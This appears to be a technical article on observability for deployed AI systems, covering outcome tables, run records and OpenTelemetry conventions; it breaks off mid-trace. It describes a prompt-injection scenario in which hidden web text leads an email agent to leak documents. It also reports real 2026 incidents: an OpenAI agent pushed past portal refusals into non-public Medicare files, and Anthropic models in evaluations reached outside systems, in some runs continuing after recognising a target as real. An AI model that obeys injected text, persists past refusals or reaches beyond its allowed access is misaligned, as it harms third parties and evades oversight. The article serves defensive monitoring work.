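# Observability for AI systems in production: recording and tracing changes in what the system brings about

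## What a changed outcome is and why ordinary monitoring misses it

Observability for AI systems means recording what a deployed system does in enough detail that people can later establish what it brought about, and why. It grew out of ordinary software monitoring, in which engineers track whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how often it fails. Organisations now use AI systems to answer customers, write code, send email and move money. Such a system can run without a technical fault and still send a document to the wrong person, so its operators need evidence of its results as well as its technical performance.

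### The parts of a deployed system

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources. It distinguishes the model, a function learned from data, from the larger system that makes the model useful. The model is commonly a small part of that system, and much of the operational risk lies in the data, the configuration, the connecting code and the programs that use the model's output.

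A request comes from a user, who may be a person or another program. The application, which is ordinary software, receives the request and assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. The prompt usually contains the developers' standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new request. In many systems the application also fetches documents from a store or the web and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. Because the developers' instructions and a fetched web page are both text in the same input, a sentence that a stranger planted in the page can act as an instruction.

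The model generates an output from this input, which may be an answer for the user or a tool call, a request to run a function or use an outside service. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which can then request another. Engineers call the system an agent when a model chooses and carries out steps in this way. The sequence ends with an effect, such as a message in somebody's inbox, a changed file or, for a retailer's refund assistant (an invented example), money in a customer's account. A run is one execution of the whole sequence, from the first input to the last effect.

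### Intended outcomes, changed outcomes and their causes

An intended outcome is the result in the world that the operator wants from the AI system, stated so that someone can check it. For example, "documents go only to people whom the user has named" can be checked, while "useful help with email" is too vague. A changed outcome is a result that departs from the intended one, whatever the reason. The text that a model produces can be a poor guide to what the system brought about. Naveed and colleagues list partly finished tasks, invalid arguments to tools and correct answers reached through unsafe actions among the faults that someone who reads only the final response can miss.

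Four kinds of cause can change an outcome. The first is an attack. For example, someone publishes a web page with hidden text, and when an agent fetches the page, the text changes what the agent does next.

A faulty change usually comes from the operator or a supplier. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and runs. A new component looked for a registry file in three places, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth, so the component fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. Its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) all passed because their author had laid out the test files using the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

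Drift is a change in the data or circumstances a system encounters while the system itself stays the same. A support assistant might answer well in spring and badly in autumn because customers have started asking about products its documents do not cover.

The model's own behaviour can also depart from the intended outcome without an attacker, an update or a shift in the data. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded executions from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, centred on code that passed its unit tests but fell short on security. The tasks came from two datasets chosen for their security content, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday programming.

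Real cases often mix these causes. In another of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved an error page into the cache that supplied a language model with news. From the error text, the model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu traces all four fabrication incidents in the study to polluted input, and so places the main remedy in the code that assembles the input. A better model might well have helped too, and anyone who looked only at the digest would have blamed the model for the fabrication.

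### Telemetry, monitoring and observability

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such data, describes three forms of it.

A log is a timestamped message. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives an example in which a planning agent records, at 10:21:03.112, that it has split a refund request into a policy check, a call to the refund service and a verification. A log line often lacks context, such as which request caused it, but this one includes an identifier, "refund 78421", that an engineer can use to find other records of the same request.

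A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate or requests per minute. Metrics take little storage and are easy to plot, but they don't preserve individual cases.

A trace records one request as it passes through a system or, for an AI system, one run. It consists of linked spans, each of which records one step, with a name, timing and further details called attributes. A run with one retrieval, two model calls and one tool call would produce a root span for the whole run and four spans beneath it. An engineer can see from the trace that the retrieval came before the first model call and what the tool call received.

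Monitoring uses this data to watch measures that someone chose in advance. *Leveraging Security Observability to Strengthen Security of Digital Ecosystem Architecture* (2024) gives a typical example, an alert to engineers when a server's processor use exceeds 80%. Observability is the ability to answer questions about the system from the data it emits, including questions that nobody foresaw. "Did the error rate pass 1% last night?" is a monitoring question. An operator is unlikely to ask "Which runs last month drew on this web page?" until the page turns out to be malicious, and can answer it only if the system recorded its sources during those runs.

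The word "observability" comes from control theory. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) credits Rudolf Kalman with introducing it in the 1960s for linear dynamical systems. Let *u(t)* be a system's inputs over time, *y(t)* its measured outputs and *x(t)* its internal state. The system is observable if someone who knows *u(t)* and the model of the system can recover the initial state *x(0)* from *y(t)*. Software engineers use the word more loosely. Nobody has equations for a production AI system that could prove its telemetry is sufficient. OpenTelemetry offers a practical test instead. An application is adequately instrumented when its developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation.

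### Why the health indicators stay normal

*Microsoft's Observability for AI systems*, a 2026 security article, describes a scenario with two agents. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page that contains hidden instructions and passes the content back. The email agent treats the content as trusted input, follows the instructions, and forwards sensitive documents to unauthorized people.

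Microsoft presents this as an illustration, not a real incident, but readers can check the reasoning for each indicator. Uptime stays normal because both agents keep responding. Latency stays normal because fetching a page and sending an email take about as long as usual. The error rate stays normal because every step succeeds: the page loads, the email agent has permission to send mail, and the mail server accepts the message. Each indicator measures whether a step completed, but the outcome differed from the intended one in who received the documents. To explain that difference, an investigator would also need to know where the email agent's input came from.

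The same gap appears in how monitoring tools define success. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, points out that common tools count a request as successful if it returns HTTP status 200, the web's code for "OK", within its time limit, regardless of what the answer contains. A conversation also depends on its accumulated history, so a corrupted history can spoil later answers even when each request looks healthy by itself. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures dominate in such systems. That claim rests more on its argument about architecture than on a count, since the catalogue is deliberately small and contains two silent entries.

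Tools can fail in this way too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies tool responses that have status 200 and the right format but contain a wrong number. In its experiments, agents tended to give a number even when a warning accompanied the suspect result, and 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong. A short prompt that allowed the reply "cannot be determined" reduced that share to 18.2%.

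Wu gives the fullest account from a live system, documenting 22 incidents over eight weeks in 2026. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automatic checks. For part of each incident, the system was failing or had already failed while every automated indicator stayed green. These phases lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The incidents establish that a system can produce wrong results for weeks while a large body of checks passes. Wu included only silent incidents, so the study cannot show what share of all failures are silent. It also covers only one system with one human operator, who classified the incidents with an AI collaborator and without independent coders.

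Conventional software has a version of this problem too. OpenTelemetry describes an online shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. That click, though, follows a fixed path that engineers can test in advance. An AI system's output can vary between runs on the same request, and its input may include text from outsiders, so far more of its behaviour is untested.

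Ordinary monitoring is still useful. Outages at a model provider show up in availability and latency, and Microsoft notes that counts of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), agent turns and retrievals can reveal unauthorised use or a change in behaviour after a model update. A change in these numbers gives an operator reason to investigate, but steady numbers are much weaker evidence that the outcomes are right.

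### What NIST found about current practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest official survey of the field. It combined a literature review with three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. (The document reports more than 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) The team began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, then expanded the review to 87 papers using participants' suggestions and the papers' own references. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team revised its categories in response to participants' comments.

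Six categories resulted:

| Category | Question | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare against are scarce or arrive late |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure give consistent service? | Logs lie scattered across distributed components |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high? | Many users ignore requests for feedback |
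| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Rules change and vary from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit to people remain unsettled |

Uptime and latency belong to operational monitoring. A changed outcome can fall under any of the other categories, and sometimes under several. In Microsoft's email scenario, for example, a security problem causes a functionality problem. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If an organisation assigns each category to a separate team, one team could therefore hold the evidence of a changed outcome while another holds the evidence of its cause.

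The most important finding for an operator is that monitoring methods and tools lack trusted guidelines and standards. Participants could not name an agreed standard for monitoring after deployment, and one remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. These are practitioners' opinions, recorded in notes by NIST staff, and the literature search ended in June 2025. The more recent review by Naveed and colleagues supports the finding, but with small numbers. Nine of its sources report the absence of standards as a problem, and two offer partial solutions, such as checklists and process frameworks.

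Much of the published advice that fills this gap comes from companies that sell monitoring products. Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review, 39 are the websites of tools. Among the 78 sources that present a tool or an approach, 45 give no formal evaluation of it, and only nine report a test in live production. One vendor, Sentry, claims that its product speeds up the resolution of incidents by 20–30%, which the review lists among claims without an evaluation. *Microsoft's Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* reasonably warns that uptime and error rates are poor indicators of quality in AI systems, but six of the seven resources in its main table of recommendations are Microsoft's own products. Vendors see many deployments, and an engineer can check each step in their accounts of how a failure happens, as with the email scenario. Their claims about how well a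 product catches such failures need separate evidence, and nobody has yet published it for most products.

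## Deciding where a changed outcome would appear

With no agreed standard for what to monitor, an operator has to work it out for each system. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor, what to monitor and how often among the field's open questions. One practical method starts from the results the operator wants and produces an outcome table. This list gives each intended outcome its possible changes, the places to look for them, the delay before anyone can know the truth, and an owner. The steps are:

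1. State each intended outcome as a sentence that someone can check.
2. List how the outcome could change and who would gain.
3. Follow the system's output forward to the point where it takes effect.
4. Choose observation points, the places where people or programs will measure the outcome.
5. Note how long it takes to learn the truth at each point.
6. Name an owner.

A team that starts from the telemetry it already collects will probably end up with more service-health indicators that miss changed outcomes.

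### Stating the outcomes of a refund assistant

The retailer's refund assistant and all its figures are invented. Customers ask it for refunds. It retrieves passages of the refund policy from a document index, looks up the order, and either calls a refund tool or declines. It handles 20,000 conversations a day, and 5% end in a refund, averaging $40, so the retailer pays 1,000 refunds a day, worth $40,000 in total.

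"The assistant handles refunds fairly" is a poor statement of an intended outcome because two reviewers could read the same case and disagree. "The assistant pays a refund only when the order meets the published refund policy" is better because a reviewer can check it against the order, the policy and the payment record.

That sentence would still be true of an assistant that never paid anyone, so it needs a second sentence alongside it, such as "every eligible customer who asks for a refund receives it within five days". Most permissions need both a sentence about wrong actions and one about wrongly failing to act, and the two often need different observation points.

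### Listing the possible changes

For each outcome, the team writes down what a departure from it would look like and who would benefit. Knowing who would benefit often helps the team work out where to find evidence. A thief who wants refund money has to receive it, so the payment records will show the payment. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of fake reviews injected into a dataset to make a model favour certain products. The seller of those products gains, so an operator could look for changes in what the system recommends and what customers then buy.

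Faulty updates and drift usually benefit nobody, so the team also needs a way to find accidental changes. Safety engineers have two established methods for this.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from US military engineering in the late 1940s, a team goes through a system part by part and records how each part could fail, what might cause the failure, what effect it would have and how anyone would notice. The refund assistant's retrieval step, for example, could return nothing, an outdated policy or the policy for another country. Many teams also score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. This ranking can be misleading because a severe failure that is easy to detect (9 × 2 × 2) and a minor one that is hard to detect (2 × 2 × 9) both score 36.

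System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more useful where harm can occur while every part works. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of what controls what, and examine each control action, meaning each command that changes something. The refund assistant's most important control action is "pay refund". STPA has four standard ways for an action to be unsafe:

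- The assistant does not pay when it should, and an eligible customer gets nothing.
- The assistant pays when it should not, and the retailer loses money.
- The assistant pays at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for example before the warehouse has checked the returned goods.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. This hardly applies to a single payment, but a temporary block on a customer's account could stay in place for months.

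Analysts then work out what could cause each unsafe action. In STPA, a controller acts on its information about the current state, and false information can produce an unsafe action even when no component is faulty. Suppose someone alters a policy document in the refund assistant's index. The index returns the altered document, the model follows it, and the payment tool issues the refund. A review of each part separately might find no failure, but an analyst who asks what could make the assistant pay when it should not has a good chance of finding the altered document.

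For deliberate attacks, a team can use ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims. The Impact tactic covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy an AI system or its data. Its techniques include denying service to other users, driving up the operator's running costs, eroding the integrity of a model or dataset, and causing financial, reputational or personal harm outside the system. For the refund assistant, financial harm could include undue refunds, reputational harm could include false statements about the policy, and personal harm could include disclosure of a customer's details.

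A small team could reasonably apply STPA's four types to every action that moves money, sends data or changes a record, then check the Impact techniques for anything it missed. FMEA is most useful where engineers already know how the parts tend to fail. None of these methods guarantees a complete list, so the team should add to it after each incident.

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts security incidents into data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user-interaction incidents. These categories help a security team decide who should respond. They are less useful for choosing where to look, since an incident in any category could cause a wrong refund.

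### Following the output to its effect

An output changes something in the world only when a person or program acts on it, so the team traces each output from the model through the application to that action.

| Output | When it takes effect | Record to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on a customer page | The customer reads it and relies on it | The page as delivered; later complaints |
| API response (data returned to another program) | The other program acts on the value | The receiving program's own records |
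| Payment | The payment provider moves the money | The payment ledger |
| Database row | A person or program next uses the row | The database's change log, compared with an independent source |
| Email | The mail server delivers it | The server's log of recipients and attachments |
| Code | The operator deploys it and it runs | The deployed version and the behaviour of the service that uses it |

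One output can have several effects. When the refund assistant pays a refund, money moves, the customer receives an email, and the stock database marks an item as returned. A purchasing program may later read that stock figure and order fewer items. Someone who traces only the payment would miss a wrong stock entry, which might leave a shelf empty weeks later. Tracing can sensibly stop where the effect leaves the organisation, or where a person makes an independent decision about it.

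### Choosing observation points

The operator can measure near the model, near the effect, or both. Near the model, the application's record of tool calls is available within seconds, and an engineer can connect each call to the prompt and documents that preceded it. But a tool call is only a request. For example, a payment provider may reject it, or the application may repeat it after a timeout and pay twice.

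The payment ledger, which is near the effect, records whether money moved, how much and to whom. But it mixes causes, since human staff also issue refunds and a faulty batch of kettles can double the day's total without any fault in the assistant. A ledger entry may also not show which conversation led to it. The operator can solve much of this problem by attaching the run's identifier to the payment. If the budget allows only one observation point for an outcome, one near the effect is usually better, because a measure near the model can miss everything that happens afterwards.

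At least one observation point for each outcome should use a record the AI system cannot write to. For example, the refund assistant might write a note after each case, such as "item damaged, refund due under policy", and a weekly report might count these notes. If someone alters the policy document, the assistant will still record every refund as due, and the report will look normal. The ledger is safer because the assistant can cause a new entry but cannot choose its wording, edit it or delete it. To confirm this, an engineer has to check the permissions of every account the assistant can use, including accounts it reaches through other tools.

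The standard of comparison also needs to be independent. If a second model grades refunds using the same document index as the refund assistant, it will read the altered policy and approve the wrong payments. Wu's unit tests passed for a similar reason, because the tests and the component were based on the same mistaken assumption about where a file was. Auditors of the refund assistant should therefore use a copy of the policy from outside the index.

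Some changed outcomes aren't recorded in the first place one would look. The ledger lists only refunds that the retailer paid, so it doesn't show when the assistant wrongly refused a customer. To find wrongful refusals, the retailer needs a sample of declined conversations, along with its complaints and card disputes. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organisations set up channels for user complaints, internal reports and alerts from suppliers. Complaints are less useful for finding errors that benefit the customer, since few customers will report a refund they weren't owed.

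### Delay and ownership

Ground truth is the best available determination of what happened. For a refund, that might be an auditor's decision about whether the order qualified. Ground truth often arrives late, so the operator also needs an early proxy, a measure available sooner that tends to rise and fall with it. The daily number of refunds in the ledger, for example, is a proxy for the number of wrong refunds.

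A proxy can rise for a harmless reason, as with the kettles. It can also stay level while outcomes get worse, for example if the assistant starts refusing 50 eligible customers a day and paying 50 ineligible ones. An operator who relies only on the proxy would miss these errors, and one who waits for the audit would lose money in the meantime. Using both costs more, but it also lets the team regularly check the proxy against the audit to see whether it still reflects actual outcomes.

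The delay belongs in the table because it limits how quickly anyone can respond. If a measure lags by seven days, checking it every hour gains the team nothing. If seven days of losses would be unacceptable, the team needs a proxy that shows the change sooner or a control that acts before the effect, such as human approval of large refunds.

The owner should be a named role that receives the measurement, can judge whether the outcome has changed and has the authority to act. For refunds, this is more likely to be the head of payments than the engineer who runs the model, because the payments team already examines the ledger. That person also needs a way to stop the assistant. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping an inventory of production models and their owners, and advises organisations to clarify who may disable a model or return to an earlier version. In its sample division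 of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer does it. An inventory of models doesn't replace the outcome table, because one outcome may depend on several models and on software that doesn't contain a model.

### The completed outcome table

The retailer's table has six outcomes. The delays run from the event to the time when the owner could know about it.

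| Intended outcome | Possible change and who would gain | Observation points | Delay | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays a refund only when the order meets the published policy | It pays for ineligible orders; dishonest customers gain | Payment ledger matched to orders; audit of a sample of refunds against a separate copy of the policy | Ledger: 1 day. Audit: 7 days | Head of payments |
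| Every eligible customer who asks for a refund receives it within five days | It refuses or delays; usually nobody gains, though a rival might | Sample of declined conversations; complaints; card disputes | Sample: 7 days. Disputes: up to 120 days | Head of customer service |
| Each refund is the amount owed and goes to the original payment method | It pays too much, pays twice or pays another account; a thief gains | Payment ledger matched to the original payments | 1 day | Head of payments |
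| Every statement to a customer about refunds matches the published policy | It invents or omits a condition; someone who wants to embarrass the retailer gains | Sample of messages as delivered; complaints | Sample: 2 days | Policy manager |
| Order details reach only the customer who placed the order | It discloses them to someone else; identity thieves gain | Delivered messages and mail-server log, matched to customer records | 1 day; unknown if the match misses the disclosure | Privacy officer |
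| The assistant connects only to outside services on an approved list | It reaches another organisation's system; an attacker gains, or nobody | Log at the network gateway; inbox for outside security reports | Gateway: minutes. Inbox: 1 day after a report | Security manager |

Now suppose the altered policy document enters the retrieval index. It appears to extend refunds to goods that do not qualify, and it reaches 1% of conversations, or 200 a day. The refund rate in those conversations rises from the normal 5% to 30%, which increases refunds from 10 to 60 a day. The 50 extra refunds cost the retailer $2,000 a day.

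The model dashboard plots response time, errors and tokens, all of which stay normal. The change appears in the ledger, where the day's refunds rise from 1,000 to 1,050 and the total refunded rises from $40,000 to $42,000. Someone could mistake this 5% increase for the effect of a busy day unless they compare the affected conversations with the rest.

The later audit gives a clearer result. Auditors find far more of the extra refunds for the same work if they sample from the ledger rather than from conversations. A random 100 of the day's 1,050 refunds should include about five extra ones, whereas daily samples of 100 from 20,000 conversations should turn up about one every four days. Waiting for the seven-day audit would still cost the retailer about $14,000, so the daily ledger check is worth having despite its ambiguity.

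### Outcomes that appear in someone else's systems

The table's last row covers effects that the operator may be unable to measure directly. Two disclosures in 2026 involved such effects from models that their developers were training or evaluating, rather than from products that customers were using. Both disclosures came from reviews that the developers began after OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production systems in July.

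In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI told the magazine that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

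In the other case, three Anthropic models reached the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the evaluations should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew about the connection.

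| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US) | Earliest incidents in April |
| Discovery by the developer | 11 or 12 August | Review began 23 July; all three identified by 24 July |
| Notification | 10 September | 27 July |
| Detection by the affected organisation | None known before the notification | None at the two organisations Anthropic reached |

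Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives 11 August as the date OpenAI discovered the incident, while the tabled documents show only that its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On either date, discovery took almost eight weeks, and notification took about another month. Anthropic notified the organisations within three days of identifying the incidents, but by then the earliest activity had gone unnoticed for about three months.

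The affected organisations were poor places to look for the changed outcomes. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Both cases came to light through the developers' searches of their own records, so they cannot establish how often outside organisations miss such activity, but they do show that an operator cannot count on an affected organisation to complain.

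The operator's best early evidence may be its own record of outgoing network traffic. In Anthropic's evaluations, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, and for much of each run they reasoned in writing as if the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. A reviewer who trusted that reasoning could have made the same mistake. A log of outgoing connections would have shown the contact regardless of the models' reasoning. Anthropic lists closer review of transcripts or network logs, and real-time monitoring of evaluation logs, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

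Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs and found the three incidents in six of them. In the four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning but continued. Someone reviewing those transcripts in real time might have been able to intervene.

A gateway check is simple for the refund assistant because the approved list contains only the payment provider and the parcel carrier. A connection to any other organisation is a departure. An address list would have helped less in the Medicare case, because the agent had first gone to the portal for routine access to public statistics. Albanese said that the portal refused some of the agent's requests before the agent got through. For an agent that browses widely, repeated refusals followed by further attempts would be a more useful early proxy than the address alone.

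Searching old records is an expensive substitute for observing changes as they happen. OpenAI said that its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to tests from November 2025. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unexpected internet activity. Infobae reports that he credited this monitoring for a notice to the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another improper access. This is the company's account of one case, and more cases would be needed to show that the alarm works reliably.

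Someone also needs to be responsible for incoming reports. OpenAI sent its email to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff first saw it in a daily check at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September. They began to validate the report on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security authorities learned of the incident nine days after the email. If staff check an inbox once a day, a report can wait up to a day, or longer over a weekend if nobody is on duty.

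The security manager who owns the last row also needs authority to notify an affected organisation, and a contact there who will act on the message. Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and had since learned to inform people "even with partial information". An early notice may turn out to be wrong and create unnecessary work for the recipient. But once the operator has credible evidence of unauthorised access, waiting is usually worse, because it keeps the recipient from examining its own logs or closing the gap. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to make reporting mandatory, but its announcement sets no deadline, so operators still have to choose their own.

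## What to record about each run

The retailer can use the outcome table to find the 50 extra refunds in its payment ledger. The ledger holds amounts, dates and accounts, so the retailer cannot tell from it why the assistant paid. An investigator also needs a record of each run, which the system has to write during the run.

### The fields of a run record

A field is worth recording if someone investigating a changed outcome could need it. The refund assistant's record needs these:

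| Field | Question that an investigator can answer with it |
|---|---|
| Start and end time of each step | What happened before the payment, and which updates were already live? |
| Conversation, trace and span identifiers | Which steps belong to one run, and which runs to one conversation? |
| Principal | Who asked, and which account did the assistant use? |
| Model requested and model that answered | Did a different model answer from the one the team tested? |
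| Prompt version | Which standing instructions did the model receive? |
| Retrieved documents, with source and hash | Which runs used the altered policy? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the model request, and what came back? |
| Permissions and policy decisions | Why did the application allow the action? |
| Output | What did the customer read? |
| Confirmed effect | Did the money move, how much, and to whom? |

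An application that logs only the model name it requests can miss a change of model. Customers of a model provider can often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which dated version handles the request. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database vendor, gives the example of a request for "gpt-4o-mini" that "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" handles. If the provider later points the general name at a newer version, the requested name in the log stays the same.

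Document names have a similar weakness, since the altered refund policy could keep its old name and place in the index. A hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, solves this because it changes whenever the text does. Retrieval systems usually split documents into passages, so the record should include a hash of the passage the model received and the identifier of the document it came from.

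A principal is any identity that can act, such as a person, a service account or an agent. A refund involves at least two principals: the customer who asked for it and the service account the assistant used to call the payment tool. If the record holds only the service account, every refund appears to come from the same principal. More principals are involved when one agent acts for another.

A policy decision is the application's own check on an action, for example a rule that refunds up to $100 need no human approval. The record should include the rule, the limit at the time and the decision. It should include refusals too, since an agent that keeps trying after a refusal may be about to cause harm, as in the Medicare case.

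The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to preserve the raw output, along with the prompts and any other request parameters, because a model will generally not give exactly the same output twice, even with the same input and standing instructions. The full text often contains personal data, so operators also have to weigh the value of keeping it against the risk to privacy.

### How three published lists differ

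The Coalition for Secure AI has the most structured list. It names ten types of telemetry, such as tool call execution and model drift detection, and matches each to the threats it could help detect. A second table gives twelve attributes for individual events. Microsoft gives its list in one long sentence. OWASP, a software security non-profit, goes into the most detail about agents in *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange guide.

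All three lists include time, identity, run identifiers, inputs, outputs and tool calls. They differ on the following:

| Field | Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Only through the OpenTelemetry conventions it recommends | Yes |
| Prompt version | Yes, as baseline telemetry | No | Prompt updates, as separate events |
| Retrieved documents | Documents fetched | Source of each retrieval | No separate entry |
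| Permission for a tool call | No | Permissions | Human approval or autonomous action |
| Policy decisions | No separate attribute | Yes | Permit or deny, with a reason |
| Writes to an agent's memory | No separate attribute | No | Source, writer, time, store and content hash |
| Stated reasoning | No separate attribute | No | Yes, where the model provides it |
| Outcome of an action | No separate attribute | Tool outputs | Yes |

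OWASP's entry for memory matters when an agent keeps notes between conversations. A false note from one conversation can change what the agent does in another a month later, and the trace of the later conversation would show only that the agent read the note. The writer's identity and the content hash let an investigator follow the note back to the conversation that produced it.

Two of the Coalition's twelve attributes suit a run record less well. Drift metrics describe a change across many runs, so a single run has no drift value. A confidence score suits a classifier, which chooses among fixed labels, better than an assistant that writes text and calls tools. Even where a provider supplies a probability for each word, a high probability does not mean that the customer was owed the refund.

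None of the lists clearly includes confirmation from the system where the effect took place. OWASP comes closest with its outcome field, and the Coalition advises investigators to examine the logs of outside components, such as web servers and databases. For the refund assistant, the payment tool's reply of "accepted" is weaker evidence than a settled entry in the ledger. A small team could start with Microsoft's list, then add the model version, the prompt version and the ledger entry. All three lists are expert advice, and none includes a test of whether these fields help investigators find causes faster.

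### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A semantic convention is an agreed name and meaning for a piece of telemetry. If one supplier's software writes "model" and another's writes "engine", an engineer has to translate before comparing them. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for the steps of a run:

| Span | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model call | One request to a model: the model requested, the model that answered, settings, token counts and why the model stopped |
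| Agent | One task given to an agent: its name, version, conversation and data source |
| Tool | One execution of a tool, with its name and, optionally, its arguments and result |
| Retrieval | One search for documents to place in the model's input |
| MCP | One message to a tool server, from the caller's side and the server's side |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to call tools running in separate programs, called MCP servers. An MCP span adds details such as the session and the request number. According to Greptime, if other instrumentation has already created a span for the tool call, the MCP instrumentation should add its details to that span instead of creating a duplicate.

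The conventions also define an evaluation event, which holds a grader's result as a score, a label and an explanation. OpenTelemetry only provides a place for the result and does not carry out the evaluation (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A week after the payment, the retailer's auditors could use this event to label the run "ineligible".

Standard instrumentation alone leaves out much of what an investigation needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the name of the requested model where it is available, but only recommends the name of the model that answered. Instrumentation records the text of messages and standing instructions only if the operator opts in. The attributes listed for a model call don't include the user's identity or the prompt version, so the operator has to add these as custom attributes.

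The conventions are also still changing. A working group began them in April 2024. Recent versions of OpenTelemetry's general conventions added the evaluation event (1.38), MCP (1.39) and the retrieval span (1.40). Wang reports that version 1.42.0, in June 2026, moved the generative AI definitions to their own repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, confirms the new location. On 21 August 2026, OpenTelemetry still labelled the conventions "Development" and the new repository had no official release, so an operator who wants a numbered version would have to use the older 1.41 series.

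This status is separate from that of OpenTelemetry as a whole. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports that the project reached the foundation's "graduated" level in May, which signals readiness for wide production use. Graduation does not freeze the names of the AI attributes.

Renaming an attribute can also cause a silent failure. Version 1.37 of the conventions renamed "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". After an upgrade, a dashboard that still searches for the old name finds no matching runs, and an engineer could take the empty chart to mean there are no problems. The operator can reduce this risk by storing the convention version with each trace and testing saved searches after every upgrade. Greptime calls building on the conventions "a reasonable bet", and Wang recommends adopting them with attention to versions. Both work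 for companies whose products use the conventions, but the advice seems sound because a team that invents all its own names will have to maintain the translations itself.

### One refund as a tree of spans

The following invented run is one of the 200 that received the altered policy document. A customer asks for a refund on opened headphones, which the published policy doesn't allow. The retailer added the attributes that begin with "shop".

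```
invoke_agent refund-assistant            14:02:07.110   6.2 s   OK
│   trace_id                        = 7c1f...e2
│   gen_ai.conversation.id          = conv-5512
│   gen_ai.agent.version            = 3.2.0
│   shop.customer.id                = cust-20417
│   shop.service_account            = svc-refund-assistant
│   shop.prompt.version             = refund-prompt-41
│
├── retrieval refund-policy-index                       0.2 s   OK
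│       shop.document.id            = returns-policy
│       shop.document.source        = policy-wiki/returns
│       shop.passage.sha256         = b81e...07
│
├── chat model-a                                        1.3 s   OK
│       gen_ai.request.model        = model-a
│       gen_ai.response.model       = model-a-2026-08-14
│       gen_ai.usage.input_tokens   = 2310
│       gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
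│
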